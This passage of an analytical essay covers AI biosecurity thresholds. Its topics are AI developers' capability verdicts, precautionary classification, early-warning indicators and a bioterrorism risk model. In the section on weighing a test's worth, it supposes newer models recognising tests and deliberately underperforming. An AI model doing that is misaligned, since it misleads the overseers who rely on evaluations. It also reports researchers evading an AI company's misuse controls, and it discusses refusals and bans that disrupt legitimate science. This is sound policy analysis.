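Readers disputed how much this changed. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant said the new approach let employees design and run evaluations "on the fly". Another replied that the old policy had not specified any evaluation in full detail either. If so, outsiders lost less than it first appears, but they can no longer expect to check a published score against a published rule. They now have to judge the quality of an argument, often without seeing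 all the evidence. The benefit is that a company can no longer clear a model by pointing to its score on an outdated test.

### The verdicts from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic made the first of these precautionary decisions in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, it could release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and it could not show this for Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the biological chapter of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company used planning trials, expert red-teaming and several sets of virology questions, but still could not rule out the level of uplift that called for ASL-3 protections. It therefore released the model with those protections, though it had not found that novices could build weapons with it.

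OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the system as High in biology. In August it did the same for GPT-5, saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

Google DeepMind came to a different verdict in November 2025, judging that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. The model may have been less useful for this purpose than its rivals, but the difference could equally come from the company's reference to expected harm or from its being less willing to act on doubt. The three verdicts do not show which explanation is right, so readers cannot use them to rank the models.

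Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reversed its position as its models improved. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, while describing the model's biological uplift as "modest". Anthropic kept CB-1 protections for successive flagship models. By then, the lower threshold no longer distinguished between these companies' best models, and debate shifted to the higher one.

Anthropic also found CB-2, the higher threshold, harder to rule out. Anterola and colleagues report that the company called the case for doing so "less clear" for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but treated neither model as having crossed the threshold. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic relied on a more specific finding, that no plan in its trial was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

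The new wording of CB-2 took effect on 26 May 2026. Two days later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic described the change there as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

Mythos 5 was the first difficult case under the new text. In June Anthropic judged that, without its safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed CB-2. The two judgments are consistent under the current wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Under the earlier wording, the first judgment would have come close to satisfying the part about significant help. It is less certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold as a whole, since the old text also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

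Later decisions have followed the same pattern. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It said that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though the company stated its uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company again split one model into two versions on 1 September and kept the extra biological safeguards on the one for general use.

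Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) again reports that the model crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. The company concluded that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

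Pointing to a model's weaknesses is a better kind of reason than pointing to a score just below a limit, because it identifies something that would have to change. If a later model overcame those weaknesses, Anthropic would need a new argument to keep it below CB-2. But the strength of this argument depends on how thoroughly Anthropic has looked for ways around the weaknesses. A skilled team might compensate for a model's failures, just as one-sentence hints improved the AI agents' answers in the laboratory test described earlier.

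Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. It already seems to be doing much of the former, though it has not declared that a model has crossed the threshold. The remaining gap is larger for the industry as a whole. Anthropic recommends that developers of models past CB-2 be able to resist even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, which would probably require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights. It does not promise to meet that standard itself if its competitors do not.

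The choice of which users a threshold covers has also affected which questions models may answer. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and Anthropic's early restrictions were lighter for advanced biology. In September 2026 the company explained that models such as Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been capable enough to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research. Its newer models are capable enough, so it now restricts a wider range of biological questions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic would have had no reason to make that change if it had considered only novices.

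### Acting on doubt

Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 are examples of precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because the developer cannot rule it out. Raman and colleagues recommend this approach in general, favouring "good, not perfect" thresholds and erring on the side of safety when data are limited.

Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely well informed. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that this happened to its long written questions about biological threats. A company that insists on proof of danger might not get it until someone has misused the model.

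Critics can reply that weak tests leave the decision to judgement, and that the company is judging its own product. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. A participant in the 2024 discussion objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy models, because holding one back could endanger the company. The reply was that the two officials only approve or reject a report arguing that the model is below the threshold. The chief executive therefore doesn't write the report, but the people who do still work for the company.

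Outside review of Anthropic's decision about whether a model has crossed a biological threshold is mostly optional. The company must obtain a review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the report leaves out information a reader would need. Crossing CB-2 does not by itself trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for one at any time. Anthropic also commissions an outside compliance check about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

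Precautionary classification offers some protection against self-interest because the company has to show that a model is safe enough, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their own products when they could have called the evidence inconclusive and done nothing. The restrictions have irritated paying customers, even if, as cynics may say, a warning also advertises a powerful model. The record on the higher threshold is less reassuring. The case that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had not crossed it was "less clear", but Anthropic still did not treat either model as having crossed it, and the company alone decided how much doubt was too much.

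A verdict also protects nobody unless the safeguards are working. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse in which the classifiers did not cover exchanges with the company's contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure is evidence that internal reporting can work, but it also shows that the company had been wrong about its own protections for most of a year, while outsiders had no independent way to find out.

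Another part of the case is that missing a real crossing costs more than a false alarm. A simple calculation shows when this justifies acting on doubt. Let *p* be the chance that the model has really crossed the threshold, *L* the expected harm from releasing such a model without the extra safeguards, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including research they obstruct. The safeguards are worth having when

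*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the loss from leaving a model without safeguards after it has crossed a threshold (*L*) is 20 times the cost of applying them (*C*). If the safeguards worked perfectly, a company should apply them whenever the chance of a crossing was above 5%. If they prevented only half the loss, the figure would be 10%. On these assumptions, a company that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would wait far too long.

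The obvious objection is that legitimate research may suffer. The classifiers cannot determine a user's purpose, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that the same information could help to develop a weapon or "a vaccine or a cure for a disease". In one of the company's cases, a scientist had used Claude to prepare a grant application concerning a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic became more concerned when it found signs that the work was for a military research body. It banned the accounts in all five of the biological cases it described, although it could not say that any of the scientists intended harm. If they were doing ordinary medical research, the bans were false alarms that disrupted legitimate work.

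The losses from restricting a model, *C*, can also grow unnoticed, because a researcher who gets a refusal may use another tool or give up. They recur with every release, whereas the harm that the restrictions are meant to prevent may never happen. They can also include deaths as well as inconvenience, for example if a vaccine is delayed. Yet if *L* is large enough, the formula seems to justify restricting almost any model.

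Two replies have some force. The first is that weak models do poorly even on the tests that strong ones have saturated, so *p* is close to zero for them and applying the formula would not mean restricting every chatbot. The second is that developers can reduce *C*. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology. If that cut the total cost by the same proportion without weakening the protection, the 5% in the example would fall to 0.75%. More accurate safeguards therefore strengthen the case for precaution. However, the size of the cut also suggests that the original restrictions blocked a lot of harmless work, and the change doesn't help virologists, who may have the most to contribute to defence.

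Developers also need time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which its teams were still building. The plan combined user vetting, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and rapid fixes when someone found a way around the safeguards. The company began using ASL-3 protections seven months later, with Opus 4. If it had started building them only after proving that a model was dangerous, it would have had to delay the model's release for months or release it unprotected. The problem is worse for models with published weights, because developers cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have.

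This argument supports building safeguards early, which a company could do without declaring that any model had crossed a threshold. The declaration is still useful because safeguards compete with other projects for staff and money, and a threshold that the next model may cross gives managers a deadline.

That benefit disappears if the company can change the threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic first added a higher threshold for these weapons in March 2025, and described it as substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 the description was significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. A month later the test became whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. This last version took effect about two weeks before Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors.

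In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's protections rather than from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is plausible for novices, but Anthropic was under pressure to meet its own standard and so had an interest in accepting it.

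Anthropic can fairly answer that the old CB-2 wording was no longer useful, because it could not distinguish the dangerous models if many models already met it on a literal reading. The company said in April that it would probably revise the text, published the change with a dated record, and gave it a separate section in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The new version is also easier to argue about because it specifies the team, the comparison year and the kind of expert the model would have to replace. These are good reasons to revise the wording, but they don't explain why the new standard had to demand more of the model, since a company could have made the old standard equally precise.

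The timing alone does not prove bad faith, since problems with a definition tend to become obvious only when a model comes close to meeting it. A company could reduce suspicion by assessing the next model it releases after a change under both the old and new wording, and publishing both results. For Mythos 5, that would have let outsiders see whether the model's limits or the new wording had kept it below CB-2.

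## Early-warning indicators: what observers watch

An AI developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, often using tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Governments and independent researchers have to work from indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a feared development is more or less likely to be under way. A rise in test scores or a suspicious order for DNA can be an indicator.

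Early-warning indicators come from an intelligence practice called indications and warning. During the Cold War, Western analysts listed the steps the Soviet Union would probably have to take before an attack, such as calling up reservists and moving fuel forward, and then watched for them. They could do this without knowing what Soviet leaders intended, because an army has to make certain preparations before it can fight. Choosing the signs beforehand also made it harder to explain them away later.

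Armies make many of the same preparations for an exercise as for an attack. In the spring of 1973, Israel went on alert over Egyptian military activity, but no attack came. Egypt attacked that October, after Israeli intelligence had taken similar activity for another exercise.

Preparations for a biological attack are harder to spot than those for a conventional military attack, because they can look like ordinary research and a small group needs far fewer of them than an army does. The German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era* proposes a broader approach that combines biological, technological and policy signals before a crisis begins. Much of the necessary data now belongs to biotechnology companies, AI developers and cloud providers, so governments can't do this alone.

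A leading indicator changes before the feared event, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same sign can be both, since a high test score comes after a model is trained but may come well before anyone misuses it. Leading indicators give people more time to act, but they are usually less certain, because a lot can still happen to prevent the event.

| Signal | Who sees it first | When it appears | Why it can mislead |
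|---|---|---|---|
| New biological datasets | Whoever collects them | Before a better design tool exists | The tool may never follow, or may not need new data |
| Model test scores | Developers and government testers | Often before release, with public reports months later | High scores may not carry over to the laboratory |
| Suspicious use of a model | The company that runs it | While someone is planning or writing | Legitimate research can look the same |
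| DNA orders | The supplier | Before the laboratory work that needs the DNA | Legitimate customers may order similar material |
| Unusual laboratory work | Colleagues and safety staff | During the work | Colleagues may not know its purpose |
| Unexplained illness | Doctors and health agencies | After people have been infected | The outbreak may be natural |

A score on the Virology Capabilities Test is an indicator, evidence that may help Anthropic judge whether a model has crossed its CB-1 threshold. Without a threshold, officials could watch scores rise for years and never decide how high was too high. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that several experts see this happening already. Researchers have produced many measurements without first settling how much risk is tolerable, so policymakers don't know what to do with the results.

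### Trends in model tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on tests of more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. AISI gave models more than 280 open-ended biology questions and compared their scores with those of people with doctorates or similar experience, who averaged 38%. In 2022 models scored about 40% below that baseline. They passed it in 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% above it, or about 61% on the test.

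AISI also tests more practical skills. In late 2024, models began to write laboratory instructions that met AISI's standard for feasibility, and AISI checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory. AI agents could do parts of a DNA design task but struggled to complete it.

In another AISI study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described success as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many.

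Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. This is compatible with Active Site's trial, in which many novices succeeded at growing cells without AI. A novice's success with AI is a sign of uplift only if they would probably have failed without it.

The public usually has to wait for evidence that developers can get by testing a model before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, published on 18 December 2025, describes the report as AISI's first public overview after two years of testing. The report covers models released up to October 2025. AISI warns readers not to treat the trends as a forecast and says it may have underestimated what the models can do.

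NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* take a broader approach, combining published research with the views of about 10 to 20 experts every six months. NTI consults experts partly because new capabilities often appear in product launches and preprints well before journals publish them. Even so, the process takes months. The first edition, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, drew on discussions with 21 experts in late 2025 and came out in March 2026.

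The spring edition reported steady, incremental progress. Experts said the period was mainly one of refinement, although one new protein design tool was free to download and about ten times faster than its predecessor. Teran argues that advances that look small individually are significant together. A survey that compares each half-year with the previous one could easily miss their combined effect. AISI partly avoids this problem by measuring models from different years against the same human baseline.

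Testing one system at a time may also miss abilities that an AI agent and a biological design tool have together, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In that case, reassuring results for each system would not show that the two are safe in combination.

### Watching the data

Observers may get an earlier sign from biological design tools than from chatbots, because developers need large amounts of good biological data to train design tools. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, based a monitoring plan on this need for data in their 2025 study *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*.

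*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, summarises the study's findings. AI tools could already design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but designing a new pathogen that could replicate itself was far beyond them. Anyone with a design would also need expertise and a well-equipped laboratory to make it.

The Academies recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute continuously monitor both biological datasets and AI models. If a dataset that could make a new capability possible appears, officials should check whether models have that capability and, if they do, look for signs of its use. For example, if researchers clearly link viruses' genetic sequences to the severity of the diseases they cause, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that trait. If a model could predictably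 generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk that someone would use it to develop a weapon.

The steps in the Academies' plan mostly lead to closer observation, whereas Anthropic's "if-then" principle leads to stronger safeguards. The plan therefore mainly lists indicators rather than triggers, which pair an indicator with an action that someone must take.

The plan is attractive because it lets useful research continue until there is a specific reason for concern. But it works only if a shortage of data is holding the tools back, and the experts Teran consulted disagreed about that. Some thought that "we have all the data points we need" and that models only had to become smart enough to connect them. If they are right, a dangerous capability could emerge without a new dataset as a warning. Others thought the existing data were too messy and incomplete for AI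 to make great leaps.

Observers also need access to the data, which is becoming harder to get. In 2026, the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs announced a design system and attributed the system's gains partly to private data and methods. Another developer, Boltz, has agreed to train models on private data from the drug company Pfizer. Teran notes that keeping such tools private may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do.

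When a private tool appears, observers may still get some warning that a public one will follow. Boltz-1, an open-source rival to AlphaFold 3, came out six months after it, with comparable abilities and a quarter of the training compute. This is only one example, and the delay could be longer if nobody else had the data needed to copy a tool.

### Viruses designed by AI

One of the Academies' indicators has arguably already appeared. Researchers used Evo, a model trained on genomes, to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Such viruses do not infect people. As a precaution, the team also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine.

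Whether this counts as predictably generating a new virus depends on the meaning of "predictably" and "new". About 5% of the designs worked, so a researcher might expect one success in every 20 attempts. The viruses that worked were all at least 92% identical to one already known. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the indicator had appeared. The Academies could have prevented this ambiguity by specifying a success rate and a degree of novelty beforehand.

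The result is consistent with the Academies' finding that AI tools were far from being able to create new pathogens, since a virus that infects bacteria is not a human pathogen. But it makes it harder to be confident about how far away that ability is.

The War on the Rocks article, written by someone who works on AI and bioengineering, rejects two extreme views. One is that a superhuman AI will invent a virus that destroys civilisation. The other is that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do. The article criticises Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two biologists with experience in AI and virus design, as too dismissive of the danger and says that such attitudes encourage complacency. This is a critic's account of their position.

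The experiment provides some good evidence for the sceptics' view. Most designs failed, the successful ones closely resembled a known virus, and turning a design into a virus still took a lot of skilled manual work. Evaluations reported by Teran also found that biological models perform poorly at predicting the effects of viral mutations and on cases unlike their training data. Experts in her first survey disagreed about genome models, which some called revolutionary and others found underwhelming.

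The critic accepts most of these limitations but expects the success rate to rise. In one kind of protein design, the best methods produced about one working design in a thousand in 2022 and one in two in 2025. A project that once required a thousand attempts might now need only a few, which a small team could manage. It is uncertain whether virus design will improve in the same way, because the parts of a virus have to work together as well as individually.

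Sceptics argue that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent one from nothing, so defences against known viruses should come first. Their position would become much weaker if later experiments showed success rates rising while the working designs became less like known viruses, and stronger if success still depended on staying close to natural ones.

RAND (2026) called the experiment a "powerful warning sign" in its introduction to a podcast on AI and biosecurity. The podcast's guest, Steph Guerra, was the lead author of a RAND study on preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she says that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Both statements can be true because an experiment can be evidence of growing danger without showing that a model has crossed a threshold.

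News of the experiment also took time to spread. NTI's survey described it in March 2026, but *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) dates a Stanford team's report of what appears to be the same work to August. An official who relied on the Stanford report would have learned of the experiment five months after readers of the survey.

### Misuse that companies detect

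AI companies can also observe what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed no private firm had published such evidence before.

Anthropic describes only one investigation as starting with a blocked request. That request, in May 2026, concerned the grant application mentioned earlier on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days of Anthropic's ban and later began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. After that, Anthropic's classifiers might have recorded fewer such requests even if the research had continued at the same pace.

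In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan bird flu experiments. Classifiers on the more capable models restricted this work to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that those models had given limited and mostly clerical help. In the third case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block this work because its stated purpose was to weaken a virus.

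The other two researchers worked on toxins and venoms, and the classifier largely let them continue. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these were trained scientists studying new compounds with possible medical uses. One of them asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. That request is a reason for suspicion, though scientists can also have innocent reasons for confidentiality.

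Stated intent is a poor indicator of biological weapons research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, as calling the problem "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic argues that people who announce a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, so a system that looks for such announcements will work best against those least likely to succeed. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

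Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common this kind of work is. A more useful figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states that Anthropic considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats, but do show that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls. If it reported ten cases next year, readers could not tell from the number alone whether misuse had doubled or detection had improved. The count would also leave out people who used other models. AISI estimates that freely available models are four to eight months behind the best private ones, and when people run a model on their own computers, there may be no company able to notice what they ask.

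### DNA suppliers and laboratories

Turning a genetic design into an organism requires DNA, which many researchers now buy from specialist suppliers. The War on the Rocks article describes these orders as the clearest point at which to intervene. A DNA order can indicate which virus a customer is working on, whereas laboratories around the world use most other supplies for routine work. An order comes later than a conversation with a chatbot, but early enough for someone to ask questions before the laboratory work begins.

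American suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders under a voluntary framework. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would require them to check orders and customers' identities. Teran notes that comparing orders with lists of known dangerous sequences may be less effective for AI-designed organisms, and that some proposals would examine what a sequence does instead. Outsiders would still learn about a suspicious order only if the supplier reported it.

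Trained laboratory staff may notice work that looks dangerous or has no obvious purpose, but automation could remove this safeguard. Teran describes a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments. For now, automated laboratories handle only particular procedures and are less flexible than a human researcher, so people are still involved in most of the work. If that changed, laboratories would need automatic checks to flag suspicious work in place of staff.

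### How much one warning is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Their test flags 90% of models with the capability, but also 20% of those without it. If the test flags the new model, the chance that it has the capability rises to only about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single result may prove little.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model was dangerous would therefore be

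90 / (90 + 180) = 1/3

The test would clear the other 730 models, including ten dangerous ones. A cleared model's chance of being dangerous would fall from 10% to about 1.4%. The test would catch nine out of ten dangerous models, but two out of three flags would be false alarms.

Whether to act on a flag depends on how drastic the action is. In the earlier example, where leaving a dangerous model without safeguards was 20 times as bad as applying them, perfect safeguards were worth having whenever the chance of danger was above 5%. The company should apply them before it runs the test, because the chance is already 10%. A flag would strengthen the case without changing the decision, but an all-clear would bring the chance below 5%, and the company could then remove the safeguards. One flag would not be enough to justify a more drastic step that made sense only above 50%.

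A company that relies on an all-clear needs to be sure that the test catches 90% of dangerous models. Suppose newer models recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, and the test caught only half of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model was dangerous despite an all-clear would then be about 6.5%, high enough to justify keeping the safeguards.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when companies monitor users, because very few users are dangerous. Suppose ten users in a million are planning an attack. A test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 20% of other users would flag nine attackers and about 200,000 harmless users. Even if the company reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the test would still flag about 1,000 harmless users, and fewer than 1% of flagged users would be planning an attack. A flag could justify a closer look at an account, but it would be very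 weak grounds for accusing anyone.

The calculation also shows why reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence. After one flag, someone who began with a 1% estimate should raise it to about 4%, and someone who began with 30% should raise it to about 66%. Sceptics and their critics may likewise draw different conclusions from the AI-designed viruses because they started with different views of how hard virus design is.

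### Whether weak signals add up

Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* sets out RAND's argument that signals which look ambiguous separately can form a recognisable pattern when analysed together. A person planning an attack might try several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from separate vendors. Each company would see only part of this activity, and RAND thinks that no organisation could build the system needed to combine the parts on its own.

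The invented test can show when this works. It flags dangerous models 4.5 times as often as harmless ones (90% against 20%), so each flag multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5. If several tests are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently,

odds after the flags = odds before × 4.5 × 4.5 × ...

The odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. One flag raises the probability to 33%, a second to 69% and a third to 91%. RAND is right in principle, because three signals that are each unconvincing alone can together make a strong case.

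However, the tests may make the same mistakes. Suppose that, among the models the first test flagged, the second flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. A second flag would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous from one in three to only about 44%. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, repeating it would not change the chance at all.

Many tests of AI models share a weakness. They measure written answers, which were a poor guide to how novices performed in Active Site's laboratory trial. Another high score on written questions would therefore add little to the existing scores, while a laboratory trial could add much more because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

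Expert opinion has a similar problem. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. Many of them have presumably read the same test results, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be.

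Analysts must also count reassuring results, because collecting only the flags could make almost any model look dangerous. Ten independent tests on a harmless model would have an 89% chance of producing at least one flag. If one test flagged a model and another cleared it, the chance that the model was dangerous would fall to about 6%, lower than before either test.

When observers monitor suspicious people rather than AI models, combining records clearly helps because it may reveal that several small purchases or conversations belong to one project. But the pattern is informative only if legitimate researchers rarely produce it. A vaccine company might also use several AI models, order DNA from more than one supplier and buy equipment elsewhere.

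Anthropic's investigations illustrate both possibilities. The subject of the chikungunya application was ambiguous, but its military link strengthened the case for concern. A hidden location was probably a weaker sign, because anyone using Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, including people doing ordinary science, would have to hide theirs. Treating it as strong evidence of dangerous research would have made many harmless users look suspicious.

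The kind of system RAND wants would therefore need information about ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones, to show how often suspicious patterns have innocent explanations. Companies and their customers would have good reasons to resist sharing that information, especially when it concerned unpublished research.

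## From a capability to a probability of catastrophe

Even if officials were certain that a model had a dangerous capability, they would not know how much likelier it had made a catastrophe. Suppose a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. The danger to the public would depend on how many such graduates there are, how many of them want to start an epidemic, how many would get caught, and how far the virus would spread. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which surveys attempts to put numbers on AI risk, notes that many of them only measure how models perform on benchmarks. It quotes a simple formula for going further:

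chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm

Tests of a model mainly help estimate the first term. A planner deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs the other two terms and an estimate of how large the harm would be.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy research group GovAI, estimates the missing terms for one scenario. In that scenario, an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose such attackers because they are among the people least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. Anterola and colleagues apply a similar procedure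 to biology, in which analysts first estimate the risk without AI and then what AI adds.

### Righetti's model

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"People" means those with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. Laboratory success is the share who could make a known virus if they had what they needed and nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those who could still do it if they had to obtain the materials and avoid detection. Intent is the chance that such a person would spend at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic. The last two quantities are the chance that the attack would kill more than 10,000 people, and the number it would kill if it did.

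Righetti drew on past terrorist plots, comparisons with other rare crimes, interviews, and a survey of specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions). This evidence was too thin to determine most of the values, so he chose them by judgement.

He then asked how the values would change if AI crossed certain capability thresholds. He defines three:

- **AI Lab Coach:** in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months.
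- **AI Ops Coach:** AI helps similar graduates write an attack plan that judges chosen by the US national security community score at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in RAND's early planning study.
- **Virus Discovery:** an expert team produces a design that most of a similar panel think likely to be comparable to COVID-19.

In Active Site's trial, AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks, which were easier than the ones Righetti specifies. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models of mid-2025 had crossed the laboratory threshold.

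The table shows his central values, with the change if AI crosses the laboratory and operational thresholds. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
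| Capable attempts a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The report's table labels the operational row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. This appears to be a mistake, because the totals fit only if the row shows the share who succeed.

Together, the three groups make about 0.008 capable attempts a year before AI crosses the thresholds and 0.057 afterwards. Righetti thinks about one in five would start an epidemic. His full calculation puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% before and 1.05% after, which he rounds to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 12.75% after.

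Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using an American figure of $8.75 million per life. At $3 million per life, a worldwide value considered in his appendix, the total would be $36 billion. Both estimates exclude lost economic output and assume that nobody has added safeguards.

If AI also crossed the virus discovery threshold, the yearly chance would rise only a little further, to 1.3%. But expected deaths would reach 52,000, because Righetti assumes the resulting epidemics would be about four times as deadly.

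The table also shows that most of the added risk comes from STEM graduates. They make up 60% of capable attempts after the change, while the share from biology PhDs falls from about three-quarters to a fifth. A security service that watched only trained biologists would then miss most capable attempts.

Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that intent would double among people without a PhD, because more of them would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without that doubling, the yearly chance in the table would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

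The operational threshold, by contrast, has no visible effect on operational success, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would be roughly offset by the lower average ability of the people who get that far with AI. That assumption is plausible, but it means the model can't show how much danger the operational threshold adds by itself.

### Why the central estimates do not multiply

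Some of the published figures look inconsistent. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750, but he puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year. Multiplying it by 1.05% gives 26,250, but his figure is 14,000.

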